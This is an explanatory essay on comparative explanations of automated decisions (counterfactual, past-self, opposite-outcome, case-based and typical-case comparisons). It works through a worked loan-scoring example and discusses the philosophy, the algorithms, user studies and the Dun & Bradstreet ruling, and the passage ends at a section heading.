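# Explaining AI decisions by comparison: when people prefer their own past, similar people or the opposite outcome

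## The comparisons an explanation can make

Banks, hospitals, employers and public bodies use automated systems to make or prepare decisions about people. Such a system takes in features, which are single items of information such as income or age, and produces a result, such as whether to grant a loan or whether to give a warning about a patient's heart. The person whom the decision concerns is the decision subject. Many of these systems have too many internal parts for anyone to work out the reasons for a decision by inspecting them, and the research field of explainable AI developed to give people reasons anyway.

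One way to explain a decision is to make a comparison. A bank that refuses a loan can compare the applicant with herself two years ago, or with a hypothetical version of herself who has a higher income. It can also compare her with someone with a similar record who was refused, with someone who got the loan, or with the sort of customer it usually approves. Or it can list everything that counted, without comparing her with anyone. There is little direct evidence so far on which kind of explanation people prefer. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiment, a survey in which participants ranked six kinds of explanation for a decision in a vignette (a short written scenario that stands in for a real decision about the participant).

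When applied to the same case, the comparisons answer different questions and identify different causes, though they can look like different wordings of one message.

### One refusal, several questions

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula, counting money in thousands:

$$\text{score} = \text{income} - 2 \times \text{debt} + 3 \times \text{years in current job}$$

In this example, a bank scores applicants by taking their income, subtracting twice their debt and adding three times their years in their current job. It approves anyone who scores at least 30. Jane has an income of 38, a debt of 12 and one year in her job, so her score is 38 − 24 + 3 = 17, and the bank refuses her. Real credit models use more features and are seldom this simple, but here readers can check each explanation against the formula.

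Jane will probably ask why the bank refused her, and that sentence hides several questions. She may want to know everything that went into the decision. She may want to know what stood between her and an approval. Perhaps a colleague on nearly the same pay got a loan last month, or perhaps the same bank lent to Jane herself two years ago. The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber sorted such questions into four forms in 2002, and Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, brought the scheme into AI:

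- **Plain fact.** Why is this so? Why did the bank refuse Jane?
- **P-contrast** (between properties). Why this rather than that? Why did the bank refuse Jane rather than approve her?
- **O-contrast** (between objects). Why this here and that there? Why did the bank refuse Jane when it approved her colleague?
- **T-contrast** (between times). Why this now and that then? Why did the bank refuse Jane this year when it approved her two years ago?

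A full answer to the plain-fact question has to cover everything that produced the result, but a contrast lets the explainer leave most of it out. Miller builds on the philosopher Peter Lipton's "difference condition", under which an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another must cite a cause that has no counterpart in the other case. If a program labels a picture "crow" and someone asks why it is not a magpie, mentioning the beak and feathers doesn't help, because magpies have them too. Weber and Van Bouwel (2009), in *Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts*, make the same point with two imaginary neighbouring cities that always suffer cholera together after heavy rain, until one year only one of them does. Rain helped to cause the outbreak, but it fell on both cities, so it can't explain the difference. The sewers can, because only the healthy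 city had just finished building them. Jane's single year in her job is like the rain. It lowers her score, but it is no longer part of the explanation when the bank compares her with someone who has also been in a job for one year.

Even the question "why refuse rather than approve?" can come from two different needs, and its wording does not show which one the questioner has. Weber and Van Bouwel distinguish a contrast with what the questioner expected from a contrast with what the questioner would like. If Jane is surprised by the refusal, she needs to know which factor she overlooked, maybe a debt she had stopped thinking about. If she wants the loan, she needs to know a factor she can change.

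Miller groups the three contrasts into two kinds. A counterfactual question compares what happened with a hypothetical alternative, the "foil". The P-contrast is of this kind, and its two sides exclude each other because the bank cannot both refuse and approve the same application. A bi-factual question compares what happened with a second actual case, the "surrogate". O-contrasts and T-contrasts are of this kind. Formally, Miller describes a situation as a pair $(M, u)$, where $M$ is the model that makes the decision and $u$ is the input. A counterfactual question concerns one such pair, while a bi-factual question concerns two, $(M, u)$ and $(M', u')$, which may differ in the input, the model, or both.

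Somebody has to construct a hypothetical alternative, and can make it differ from Jane in exactly one respect. A real second case only has to be found, but its full record will include other differences that nobody would have picked.

The question of why two cases got the *same* result matters for automated decisions but fits the four forms badly. Weber and Van Bouwel call this a comparative question (why did both John and Peter steal something?) and remark that the literature on explanation had largely neglected it. Miller allows it as a kind of bi-factual question, asked by someone who expected the results to differ. Any explanation that cites a similar applicant whom the bank also refused is naturally read as answering this question.

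### What Jane learns from each explanation

A *complete explanation* lists all the factors behind the decision and makes no comparison. It answers the plain-fact question. For Jane it would read: "Your income added 38 points, your debt took away 24, and your year in your job added 3. That makes 17, and approval starts at 30." Jane could work out the rest herself if she had the formula, but the explanation doesn't show her what is normal. Debt is the only item with a minus sign, so it looks like the reason she was refused, and the 3 points for her job look like a small bonus, though someone with six years in a job would get 18.

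A *contrastive explanation* is an explanation of why this outcome occurred rather than, or unlike, another. Three types matter here.

A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different about the person for the outcome to change. It answers the P-contrast. One example is "With an income of 51, the bank would have approved you." It would be equally true to say that the bank would have approved her with a debt of 5.5, or with five years and four months in her job.

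A *past-self comparison* answers the T-contrast by comparing a person's present record with an earlier one that got a different outcome. It might read, "Two years ago your income was 42, your debt was 6 and you had been in your job for five years. The bank approved you. Since then your income has fallen by 4, your debt has doubled and you have changed jobs." Her old score was 45. She has since lost 28 points: 12 for the higher debt, 12 for the job change and 4 for the lower income.

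An *opposite-outcome comparison*, or O-contrast, compares the person with someone who got the opposite result: "Another applicant had an income of 40, a debt of 6 and one year in the job. The bank approved that applicant." The other applicant scored 31, which is 14 more than Jane, and debt accounts for 12 of those 14 points. Time in the job accounts for none of them, though it mattered as much as debt in the comparison with her own past.

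A *case-based explanation* cites one or more similar past cases, usually with the same outcome. For example, Jane might be told, "The bank also refused an applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 12 and one year in the job." That applicant scored 19. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) gives an even less detailed example, in which the system attributes a refusal to the application's similarity to earlier applications that failed. A similar case doesn't by itself show what caused the refusal. Jane learns that the bank treats records like hers consistently, which may be what she wanted to know. But the refused stranger and the approved one differ only in debt, so comparing them identifies debt as a cause, which the refused case alone can't do.

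Finally, the bank can compare Jane with a *typical case*, a real or averaged person who represents a group. It might tell her, "Our typical approved applicant has an income of 55, a debt of 8 and six years in the job." That person scores 57, which is 40 points more than Jane. Income accounts for 17 of those points, time in the job for 15 and debt for only 8.

The table sets out where each comparison record gains its lead over Jane's 17 points.

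| Comparison | Question it answers | Income, debt, years | Score | Lead from income | Lead from debt | Lead from job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual (income) | P-contrast | 51, 12, 1 | 30 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual (debt) | P-contrast | 38, 5.5, 1 | 30 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Past self | T-contrast | 42, 6, 5 | 45 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Opposite outcome | O-contrast | 40, 6, 1 | 31 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
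| Similar, same outcome | Why the same result? | 40, 12, 1 | 19 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Typical approved applicant | O-contrast | 55, 8, 6 | 57 | 17 | 8 | 15 |

Every row is accurate, and all of them come from the same formula applied to the same refusal. But Jane would blame her debt, her income, or both her debt and her change of job equally, depending on which row the bank chose to show her.

The rows about real people can also mislead, because closing the biggest difference may not be enough to change the decision. If Jane compares herself with the approved stranger, she might conclude that debt is the problem and pay hers down from 12 to the stranger's 6. Her score would rise to 29, and the bank would refuse her again. The stranger's extra 2 of income looked minor, but without it the stranger would also have fallen short of 30. The comparison with her past self has the same problem, since restoring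 only her old debt gets her to 29, and so does restoring only her five years in the job. A counterfactual explanation avoids this because it is defined as a change that would be enough to reverse the decision.

The six explanation types that Ahn and colleagues tested are close to this list, but they include two case-based explanations, one short and one thorough, and leave out the typical case. The types also differ in length. The three contrastive explanations give only a minimal set of causes, while the complete explanation and the thorough case-based one cover everything, so a preference for one type can partly reflect how much information people want.

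### Searching for the smallest change

We can find Jane's counterfactuals by hand by changing one feature at a time, holding the others fixed, until the decision flips. She is 13 points short. Each extra thousand of income adds 1 point, each thousand less of debt adds 2, and each extra year in her job adds 3, so she needs 13 thousand more income, 6.5 thousand less debt, or four and a third more years in the job. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) used this procedure with a model trained on real loan data. A dashboard plotted the value of each feature at which the model changed its decision. For one customer with an income of $30,000, the decision changed at $42,000.

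Moving one feature at a time gets clumsy when there are many features, and it fails when no single change is enough. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a search over all features at once. They want the input closest to the real one that produces the desired result, and they find it by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x_i, x')$$

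Here $x_i$ is the person's actual record, $x'$ is a candidate record, $f_w$ is the trained model with weights $w$, $y'$ is the target result (30, in Jane's case) and $d$ is a measure of distance. The squared term penalizes missing the target, and the distance term penalizes departing from the actual record. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the first penalty counts relative to the second. When $\lambda$ is small, the total penalty is lowest for a record that is almost unchanged and misses the target. So the procedure solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$, and solves again until the candidate's result is close enough to $y'$.

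The search for a counterfactual uses the same optimiser as model training, but it adjusts one data point while the weights stay fixed, instead of adjusting the weights while the data stay fixed. Starting from several random points can produce different counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues consider this useful because a varied set may serve a person better than the single nearest one.

Everything now hangs on the distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes after dividing each by a measure of how much that feature varies among people:

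$$d(x_i, x') = \sum_{k \in F} \frac{|x_{i,k} - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

$$\mathrm{MAD}_k = \operatorname{median}_{j \in P}\Bigl(\bigl|X_{j,k} - \operatorname{median}_{l \in P}(X_{l,k})\bigr|\Bigr)$$

$F$ is the set of features, $P$ is the set of people in the data, and MAD stands for median absolute deviation. A feature's MAD is the median (middle value) of people's distances from the feature's own median. Without this scaling, the nearest route to approval would depend on the units. Jane's three routes are changes of 13, 6.5 and 4.3, so the job would count as the nearest only because it is measured in years, which gives small numbers.

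Suppose the MAD among the bank's applicants is 10 for income, 3 for debt and 2 for years in the job. Then the income route has a length of 1.3, the other two are about 2.2 each, and the search returns an income of 51. If debts varied twice as much, with a MAD of 6, the debt route would shrink to about 1.1 and the search would return a change to Jane's debt instead, even though her record and the formula are the same. The spread of other people's records can therefore determine which of her features a counterfactual explanation mentions, although the explanation mentions no other person.

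Adding up absolute changes also tends to keep the number of changed features low. With these MADs, changing income by one MAD adds 10 points, against 6 for debt or the job, so the whole change goes into income. Squared distance penalizes a large change to one feature much more heavily than small changes to several, so it tends to spread the change out. On raw units, it would give Jane an income of 38.9, a debt of 10.1 and 3.8 years in her job. Those values bring her score to 30, but they would be awkward to put in a letter.

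Wachter and colleagues encountered a worse problem with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, admission test score and race. They looked for changes that would give each student exactly the average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 3.1 and a test score of 39, the unscaled squared distance lowered the grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the test score, while the MAD-weighted distance lowered the test score to 34 and did not change the grade average. For other students, the unscaled version produced grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, which are impossible. For the two Black students in their table, the changes needed to reach the average included being white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

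The search treats each feature as if it could change without affecting the others. Wachter and colleagues admit this but defend it, arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a layperson. But if Jane gets her income of 51 by changing employers, her years in the job fall to zero, her score is 27, and she would have needed 54.

The word "because" is also ambiguous. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that counterfactuals come in five types under two main forms. A necessary reason is a part of the record where any change would alter the decision. A sufficient reason is a set of new values that would alter the decision. They show that nearly all existing methods belong to a single family, which produces sufficient reasons for one individual. Jane's income of 51 is a sufficient reason. She has no necessary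 reason in their strict sense, because a change to her income could be a pay cut, and she would still be refused. If the bank cites income and she concludes that nothing else could have helped, she has mistaken a sufficient reason for a necessary one.

### Finding real people to compare with

For a comparison with an actual applicant, the bank searches its files instead of the space of all possible records. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, use the established names: the nearest *like* neighbour is the closest past case with the same outcome, and the nearest *unlike* neighbour is the closest one with a different outcome. *DisCERN* (2021) writes the search for the unlike neighbour as

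$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x' \in X} d(x, x') \quad \text{with } y' \neq y$$

where $X$ is the store of past cases and $y$ and $y'$ are the outcomes. Replace $y' \neq y$ with $y' = y$, leave out the person's own record, and the same search supplies a case-based explanation.

Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021), in *NICE*, measure the distance between two people by adding up their differences on each feature, which can be a number or a category. For a number, such as income, they divide the difference by the feature's full range in the data. For a category, such as profession, the difference is 0 if the two people match and 1 if they do not. Each feature therefore adds at most 1 to the total.

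Whatever scale one picks, the approved stranger is more like Jane today than her approved past self from two years ago is. Her past self differs from her more than the stranger does in income (4 against 2) and job tenure (4 years against none), and equally in debt. A search for the nearest approved record would therefore pass over her own past. The nearest approved hypothetical Jane, again on any scale, can never be farther from her than the nearest real approved applicant, because the hypothetical search covers every possible record, including that applicant's. This is the technical reason why counterfactual explanations involve smaller changes than comparisons with real people do.

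Brughmans and colleagues use the real neighbour to build a hypothetical record. Their algorithm copies the neighbour's values into the person's record one feature at a time, keeps the best swap at each step, and stops when the decision flips. Jane and the approved stranger differ in income and debt. Copying the income gives 19 and copying the debt gives 29, so the version designed to make few changes keeps the debt swap. The result is still a refusal, so it copies the income too, reaches 31, and stops, having rebuilt the stranger's entire record. More often it can stop earlier, with a mixture of the two people's values. It always finds an answer, since in the worst case it ends at the neighbour. Other versions are designed for short distance or for plausibility, meaning closeness to the kind of record that occurs in the data. Over 40 datasets, Brughmans and colleagues found that gains in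 plausibility meant more changes and greater distance.

Some papers use "counterfactual explanation" for real cases as well as hypothetical ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) treats retrieving the nearest unlike neighbour, the most similar real case with the other result, as a way to generate counterfactual explanations. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses the real neighbour because a real case is certain to be realistic, and also calls it a counterfactual explanation. The difference is considerable for the person the decision is about, because the bank could be describing Jane with more money or somebody else. Here, "counterfactual explanation" means only the hypothetical kind, and a comparison with a real person who got the other result is an "opposite-outcome comparison".

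"The other result" also needs a definition. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* looks for a case with a different prediction from the model. *DisCERN* looks for a different recorded outcome. Brughmans and colleagues require a different prediction that the record confirms. In lending, the prediction and the recorded outcome can differ, because the record often shows whether a borrower repaid. The model in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, for example, predicts default. A borrower who repaid and an applicant whom the model would approve are different comparisons for Jane, and only the second concerns the decision she is asking about.

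Keane and Smyth found that close real cases with the opposite outcome are rare. They checked 20 standard datasets by pairing every case with every case on the other side of the decision and counting the features that differed. They call a counterfactual good if it differs in at most two features. In a credit dataset with 653 applicants and 15 features, 99.9% of some 106,000 pairs differed in five or more features, leaving only about a hundred closer pairs. A German credit dataset with 20 features gave the same percentage. The count is strict, since incomes of 40,000 and 40,001 register as different, but good pairs were still very rare when Keane and Smyth treated values within 1% of each other as equal. Jane's approved neighbour differs from her in only two features, but the model in her example has only three. A real bank would often have to show her someone who differs in about six ways,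 or leave out some differences without knowing whether they mattered.

Similarity can also be measured with the trained model itself, as in the case-based methods that Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) describe in *Explaining Explanations in AI*. The crudest version compares only final scores. An applicant with an income of 59, a debt of 24 and two years in the job would then match Jane perfectly, because both score 17 (59 − 48 + 6). This match is faithful to the bank's formula, but Jane might not consider the applicant similar to her, since she earns far less and owes half as much.

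### Typical cases and earlier records

A typical case can be an average. The bank takes the mean or median of each feature over all approved applicants and presents the result as a person, who may match nobody in its files. The bank can instead pick a real person who represents the group well, called a "prototype". An algorithm called ProtoDash chooses a small set of prototypes and weights each by importance. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) used ProtoDash on a credit model and let it select more than ten prototypes for each outcome. The study kept only the one with the highest weight and showed it with every case.

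Unlike the nearest case, the typical case need not depend on the decision subject. The bank can show the same approved applicant to everyone it refuses. The typical case is also well inside the approved group. Jane's typical applicant has 57 points when 30 would be enough, so a reader who took that record as the standard would greatly overestimate what the bank requires.

One typical person may not be enough to represent a group. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) describes a use of ProtoDash in lending where the algorithm settled on two prototypes for the dataset, but experts in the field wanted three or four. ProtoDash can also explain a decision about one applicant. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) describes how, in IBM's toolkit, it gives a loan officer a case-based explanation by showing past customers with profiles similar to the applicant's and repayment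 records that match the model's prediction. The same algorithm can thus produce two of the types of explanation, depending on whether it has to represent a whole group or find people similar to one person.

Comparing an applicant with their own past doesn't require a distance measure or a search. The bank looks up the applicant's earlier application and the decision it made then, and lists what has changed. This is the easiest of the comparisons to compute, but in 2021 Miller knew of no work in explainable AI on questions of the form "why this result now and that one last time?"

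Comparing an applicant's present result with her past one is difficult because the model may have changed as well as the person. If the bank approved anyone with 15 points two years ago, Jane's present record, at 17, would have passed then, and she would have been refused this time because the bank had become stricter. An accurate list of the changes in her record would therefore misidentify the cause. To rule this out, the bank has to keep both the old model and the old record, then run today's record through the old model and the old record through today's model. If the old record passes and today's record fails under both models, the change in Jane explains the change in the result. An applicant who has never dealt with the bank before has no earlier record, so the bank can't make this comparison for her.

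## The case for comparison with the opposite outcome

Even when a refused applicant has no earlier record, the bank can compare her with a hypothetical version of her that it would have approved, or with a real applicant it did approve. The argument for both is that someone who asks why the bank refused her wants to know what separates her from an approval, so reasons that apply equally to approved applicants are of little use to her. Philosophers and psychologists developed this argument by studying how people explain things to one another, mostly long before anyone applied it to automated decisions.

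### Surprise, relevance and difference

The psychologist Denis Hilton linked explanation to surprise. People tend to ask why when they expected something else. Miller points out that an explainer who knows what they expected can work out what they are missing. If Jane expected the loan, she is missing something about how the bank decides, and a full list of reasons would mostly repeat what she already knew. Hilton and Ben Slugoski added that people explain events by unusual conditions. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, gives their example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Faulty seals explain the explosion better than oxygen in the air does, because every shuttle launches through oxygen but most have sound seals.

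Germund Hesslow proposed a two-part test of relevance. Suppose a barn burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay, and we compare it with other barns that did not burn. A cause explains the fire if the other barns would also have burned with it, and if this barn would not have burned without it. The cigarette passes both parts. Oxygen fails the first part because the other barns had it too.

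We can run this test on Jane if we read "without it" as "with the other person's value instead". The typical approved applicant has an income of 55, a debt of 8 and six years in the job. If we gave that person one of Jane's values at a time, the score would be 40 with her income, 49 with her debt and 42 with her one year in the job. Each score would still get the loan, so no factor passes alone. Jane's income and one year together would lower the score to 25, and the bank would refuse the loan. The typical applicant's income and six years would raise Jane's score to 49, and she would get it. No other pair passes. So Jane's income and short time in the job explain the refusal relative to this applicant, and her debt is not part of the explanation. Relative to the approved stranger who also had one year in the job, her debt and slightly lower income pass the test, but only together.

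Peter Lipton's difference condition also excludes causes that have a counterpart in the other case. *Making a Difference* gives the example of two men, Smith and Jones, of whom only Smith developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis. If only Smith had untreated syphilis, that explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis. If Jones had it too, Smith's syphilis still caused his paresis but doesn't explain why only he developed it.

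Lipton was arguing against the philosopher David Lewis, who required only that an explanation cite a cause of what happened that would not have caused the alternative, had it occurred. Smith's syphilis meets that requirement even if Jones also had syphilis, because Smith's infection could never have given Jones paresis. Under Lewis's rule, but not Lipton's, the bank could explain why it refused Jane and approved her colleague by citing Jane's debt, even if the colleague owed the same amount.

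Lipton also addresses whether the contrast should be a hypothetical self or another person. He thinks that when we ask why Smith rather than Jones fell ill, we are often asking only about Smith. We would like to compare him with a Smith who stayed healthy, but we use Jones as a stand-in because nobody can observe that healthy Smith. On this view, the approved stranger matters to Jane because he stands in for an approved Jane. But a bank with an automated system can enter a different income into the model and observe the hypothetical Jane's result directly. This removes one reason to compare Jane with a stranger, though she may have others.

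### From contrastive questions to contrastive answers

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science for his 2017 review. He concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they don't mention the alternative. He also argued that laypeople will find contrastive explanations of AI decisions more intuitive and more valuable, but the review contains no experiment in which people chose between contrastive and complete explanations from a machine.

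Part of Miller's reasoning is about the effort a full explanation takes. A short story about a fatal car accident, used in psychology experiments, contains over 20 events and 30 causes, but people cite only a few of them when they explain the death. Miller considers the reply that an AI model may involve far fewer causes, so a full explanation might be manageable. Jane's bank, for example, uses only three features, which are easy to list. He answers that length isn't the only issue, because people seem to be "cognitively wired" to process contrasts. But the evidence for that comes mainly from how people explain accidents, illnesses and each other's behaviour, and someone dealing with a bank may have other concerns. Jane could ask a contrastive question and still want the full list because she doesn't trust the bank to choose which reasons to show her.

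Some also dispute that every "why" question contains a hidden contrast. Van Bouwel and Weber, whose four forms of question Miller adopted, think that some people are simply curious why something happened, without comparing it to anything else, and want a full causal explanation.

Studies of people using computer systems support the claim about questions. Miller cites two from 2009. In one, users of context-aware applications often asked "Why not?", and in the other, users of a virtual aviation pilot particularly wanted information about contrast cases. He also cites a 2019 study of clinicians who used AI-driven diagnosis in intensive care. Some wanted real cases for comparison, namely past patients with similar symptoms and vital signs but not necessarily the same diagnosis. All three studies recorded what people wanted to know, but researchers would have to offer people several answers to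 learn which they prefer.

### Two studies of decision-tree explanations

Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues did this in two experiments, reported in *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions* (2023). A decision tree makes its prediction through a series of questions about features, so the branch a case follows can serve as an explanation.

The 83 valid participants in the first experiment played either a childcare centre director using AI to predict which children would get a place or a telecom sales representative using it to predict which customers would leave. They guessed each result, saw the AI's prediction, and then compared two explanations side by side. The basic explanation gave only the branch, while the contrastive one began with a reason to expect a different result. For example, children who already have good childcare are usually far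 more likely to go on the waiting list than to get priority, but those whose parents also have challenging jobs and whose health is average almost always get priority.

Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in 112 of 205 childcare judgements and the basic one in 45. In the telecom cases, they preferred the contrastive one in 117 of 252 judgements and the basic one in 78. In the remaining judgements, they favoured both or neither. Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in the telecom cases only when the prediction differed from their own guess, which is consistent with Hilton's account, but in the childcare cases they preferred it whether or not the prediction matched their guess.

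The contrastive explanations were also about twice as long, averaging 60 words against 29, because each contained the branch plus extra material. Participants may have preferred them just for the additional information. Maruf and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the preference, because one kind of contrastive explanation had no clear advantage. That kind covered cases where the result was expected and the only surprise was that some feature had no effect. Participants preferred it by 8 to 6 in the childcare cases and rejected it by 20 to 14 in the telecom cases. The numbers are small, but a contrast seems to be useful when it concerns the result.

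In the second experiment, 89 valid participants imagined they were patients whom an AI system had rated at high or low risk of a coronary event. After a basic explanation, each participant received a goal and picked at least three of six follow-up questions. Maruf and colleagues combined the order of everyone's choices into a ranking of the questions for each goal.

| Follow-up question | Goal: understand the prediction | Goal: change it | Goal: keep it |
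|---|---|---|---|
| Which changes would give me the other prediction? | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Why didn't I get the other prediction? | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| What if one factor changed? | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Which changes would leave my prediction the same? | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Which factors does the system use? | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Which factors does it not use? | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Counterfactual explanations answer the question of how to get the other prediction. That question was very popular, even among people whose only goal was to understand. The more literal contrastive question, why they didn't get the other prediction, was much less popular. People seem to have been more interested in how to change the result than in why they got it.

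Participants' ratings of the answers give the counterfactual less support. When the goal was to change the prediction, they rated the counterfactual's usefulness at 6.27 out of 7 and the basic explanation's at 5.12. When the goal was to understand the prediction, the ratings were 6.05 and 5.90, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Neither experiment involved real decisions about the participants, and in the first they didn't play the person the decision was about. In the second, each goal came with a different patient, so features of the patient may have influenced the choices. Participants also couldn't ask for a comparison with a real patient or with their own past. Ahn and colleagues' 2025 survey included comparisons of those kinds.

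### Understanding, contesting and changing a decision

Another argument for comparison with the opposite outcome doesn't depend on what people say they prefer. Wachter and colleagues say counterfactual explanations should help people understand a decision, contest it, or change the result next time. If the bank tells Jane that an income of 51 would have been enough, she knows how far short she fell and has a target. She may also have grounds for a complaint. If she earns 52 but the bank has 38 on file, she can tell from the letter that the bank refused her loan because of the error.

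But a single counterfactual can only help someone find errors in the features it mentions. Suppose the bank recorded Jane's income correctly but listed her debt as 12 when she owes 5. With the correct figure she would score 31 and get the loan, but a letter that mentions only her income gives her no reason to check her debt.

A comparison with a real person can also support a complaint of unfair treatment. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that decision subjects may want to know whether the system is treating them fairly, as well as what they could do differently next time. A hypothetical version of Jane can help her see what to do next time. But if she suspects unfair treatment, she needs to know how the bank treats other people, and an approved applicant with a weaker record than hers would be strong evidence. The bank chooses whom to show her, though, and has little reason to choose that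 applicant.

European law now gives counterfactual explanations some support. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated system run by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The company told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it disclosed suggested her credit was very good. She went to the data protection authority, and the dispute reached an administrative court in Vienna. A court-appointed expert thought she should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

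In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. For profiling like the credit assessment in this case, the Court said the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result.

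This allows counterfactual explanations and comes close to endorsing them, but doesn't require them. The Court of Justice of the European Union also said that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used. Jane couldn't learn that from a letter that mentioned only her income, so one counterfactual might not be enough. A comparison with a real applicant might also reveal that applicant's protected data. If a company believes that an explanation contains such data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person seeking the explanation may see.

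The Court based the right mainly on people's need to express their point of view and contest the decision. It did not mention helping them get a better result next time, the purpose for which Maruf and colleagues' participants found counterfactuals most useful. The judgment is about what people are entitled to, so it can't establish what they would prefer.

### When the system chooses the wrong contrast

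A contrast is only useful if it matches the one the person has in mind. Miller retells a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and he replied, "That's where the money is." The journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

An automated system could make the same mistake, but this is less likely because there are few possible results. When a bank can only approve or refuse, it can safely guess that a refused applicant is thinking of an approval. The childcare system had three possible results: priority, the waiting list and rejection. Parents whose child is on the waiting list could be wondering about either of the other two. In their first experiment, Maruf and colleagues had the program choose the alternative that one of the child's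 features made most likely. For follow-up questions, they recommend that users name the alternative themselves.

Even with only two possible outcomes, the system can compare Jane with the wrong person. If she is thinking of her colleague who got the loan, comparing her with a hypothetical Jane who has an income of 51 doesn't explain why the colleague got it and she didn't, because the colleague may earn no more than she does.

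The broadest contrast, "why this rather than not this?", doesn't solve the problem. Miller reports Lipton's argument that answering it means giving all the causes, which loses the advantage of a contrast. Miller suggests that a system could ask people what they expected, or infer it from what is unusual about the case or even from their gestures and eye movements. A bank that sends its decisions by letter can't observe Jane, but it can give her a menu of questions. Mittelstadt and colleagues also call for interactive explanations, so that people can question and contest a decision.

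In Maruf and colleagues' second experiment, the more strongly participants agreed that an explanation addressed the question they had picked, the more complete and useful they found it (correlations of 0.67 and 0.63, respectively). This is some evidence that matching the question matters, but the same people gave all the ratings, so a general liking for an explanation could have raised every score.

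### When many changes would reverse the result

Jane could have got the loan if her income, her debt or her time in the job had been different, or if several of these had differed by smaller amounts. The possible combinations are countless, so giving her just one change or combination as the explanation seems arbitrary.

Lipton helps explain why this happens. Asking what would have been different about Jane if the bank had approved her means reasoning backwards from a result to its causes, and such questions are often too vague to have one answer. For example, we can confidently say that Johnson would not have won the race if he had never trained, but it is much harder to say what would have been different beforehand if he had lost.

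A formal measure of responsibility doesn't choose between Jane's options either. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern give each cause a responsibility of

$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before changing this cause could reverse the result. Jane's income, debt and time in the job could each reverse the refusal alone. $N$ is therefore 0 for all three, and each gets the maximum score of 1.

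Psychology offers better guidance on which counterfactual to choose. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants read about a Mr Bianchi, who came home late and found his wife unconscious; she later died. He had stopped at a bar, but delays outside his control, such as unusual traffic, had also held him up. When asked to change the story so that it ended differently, participants overwhelmingly removed the stop at the bar. Other experiments found that people tend to undo unusual events, recent events and socially inappropriate actions. The Bianchi experiment suggests choosing a counterfactual that changes something within the person's control. Jane may be able to pay off some debt, but she can only wait for another four years in her job to pass. The distance formula doesn't account for control unless someone builds it in.

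The bank could also give Jane several options. Maruf and colleagues did this in their second experiment, excluding changes to age and gender. One high-risk patient learned that the prediction would change if his total cholesterol fell from high to any lower category, or if his HDL cholesterol went from borderline to optimal. A similar letter to Jane could list her three single changes in one sentence. She would then know about every feature in the formula and could check each for errors.

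This gets harder as the number of features grows. The childcare data have only five features, each with three to five possible values, yet they allow 405 different records. Maruf and colleagues note that the number of combinations grows exponentially, so for a realistic credit model someone would have to decide which routes to leave out. Comparing Jane with one real applicant avoids a long list of routes. But that applicant's record will usually differ from hers in several ways, and Lipton leaves open what an explanation should cite when it does.

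## The case for comparison with one's own past

When the bank compares Jane with another applicant, she can't tell how else that person differs from her. The bank's files cover income, debt and years in the job, but the approved applicant may also have a working spouse, wealthy parents or a cheaper home. Most of these hidden differences disappear if the bank compares Jane with her own earlier record. Two years ago, she had the same education and start in life, so she can hardly object that the bank is holding her to the standard of someone luckier.

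Jane has also met this standard before, when she had an income of 42 and a debt of 6. She may never earn 55, as the typical approved applicant does. She can check her past figures against her bank statements and catch errors in the letter, such as a debt she never had. The bank doesn't have to reveal anything about its other customers either.

In Ahn and colleagues' survey, participants rated the past-self comparison about as highly as the complete explanation when the decision was a prediction of a late arrival. One participant praised it because it "relates to me more and compares less with others". But most of the evidence comes from psychology research on self-evaluation, meaning how people judge their own abilities, looks or success. Participants in that research were not reading explanations of automated decisions, so the results show how people use their own past but not whether they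 want a bank to mention it when explaining a decision.

### How people use their own past

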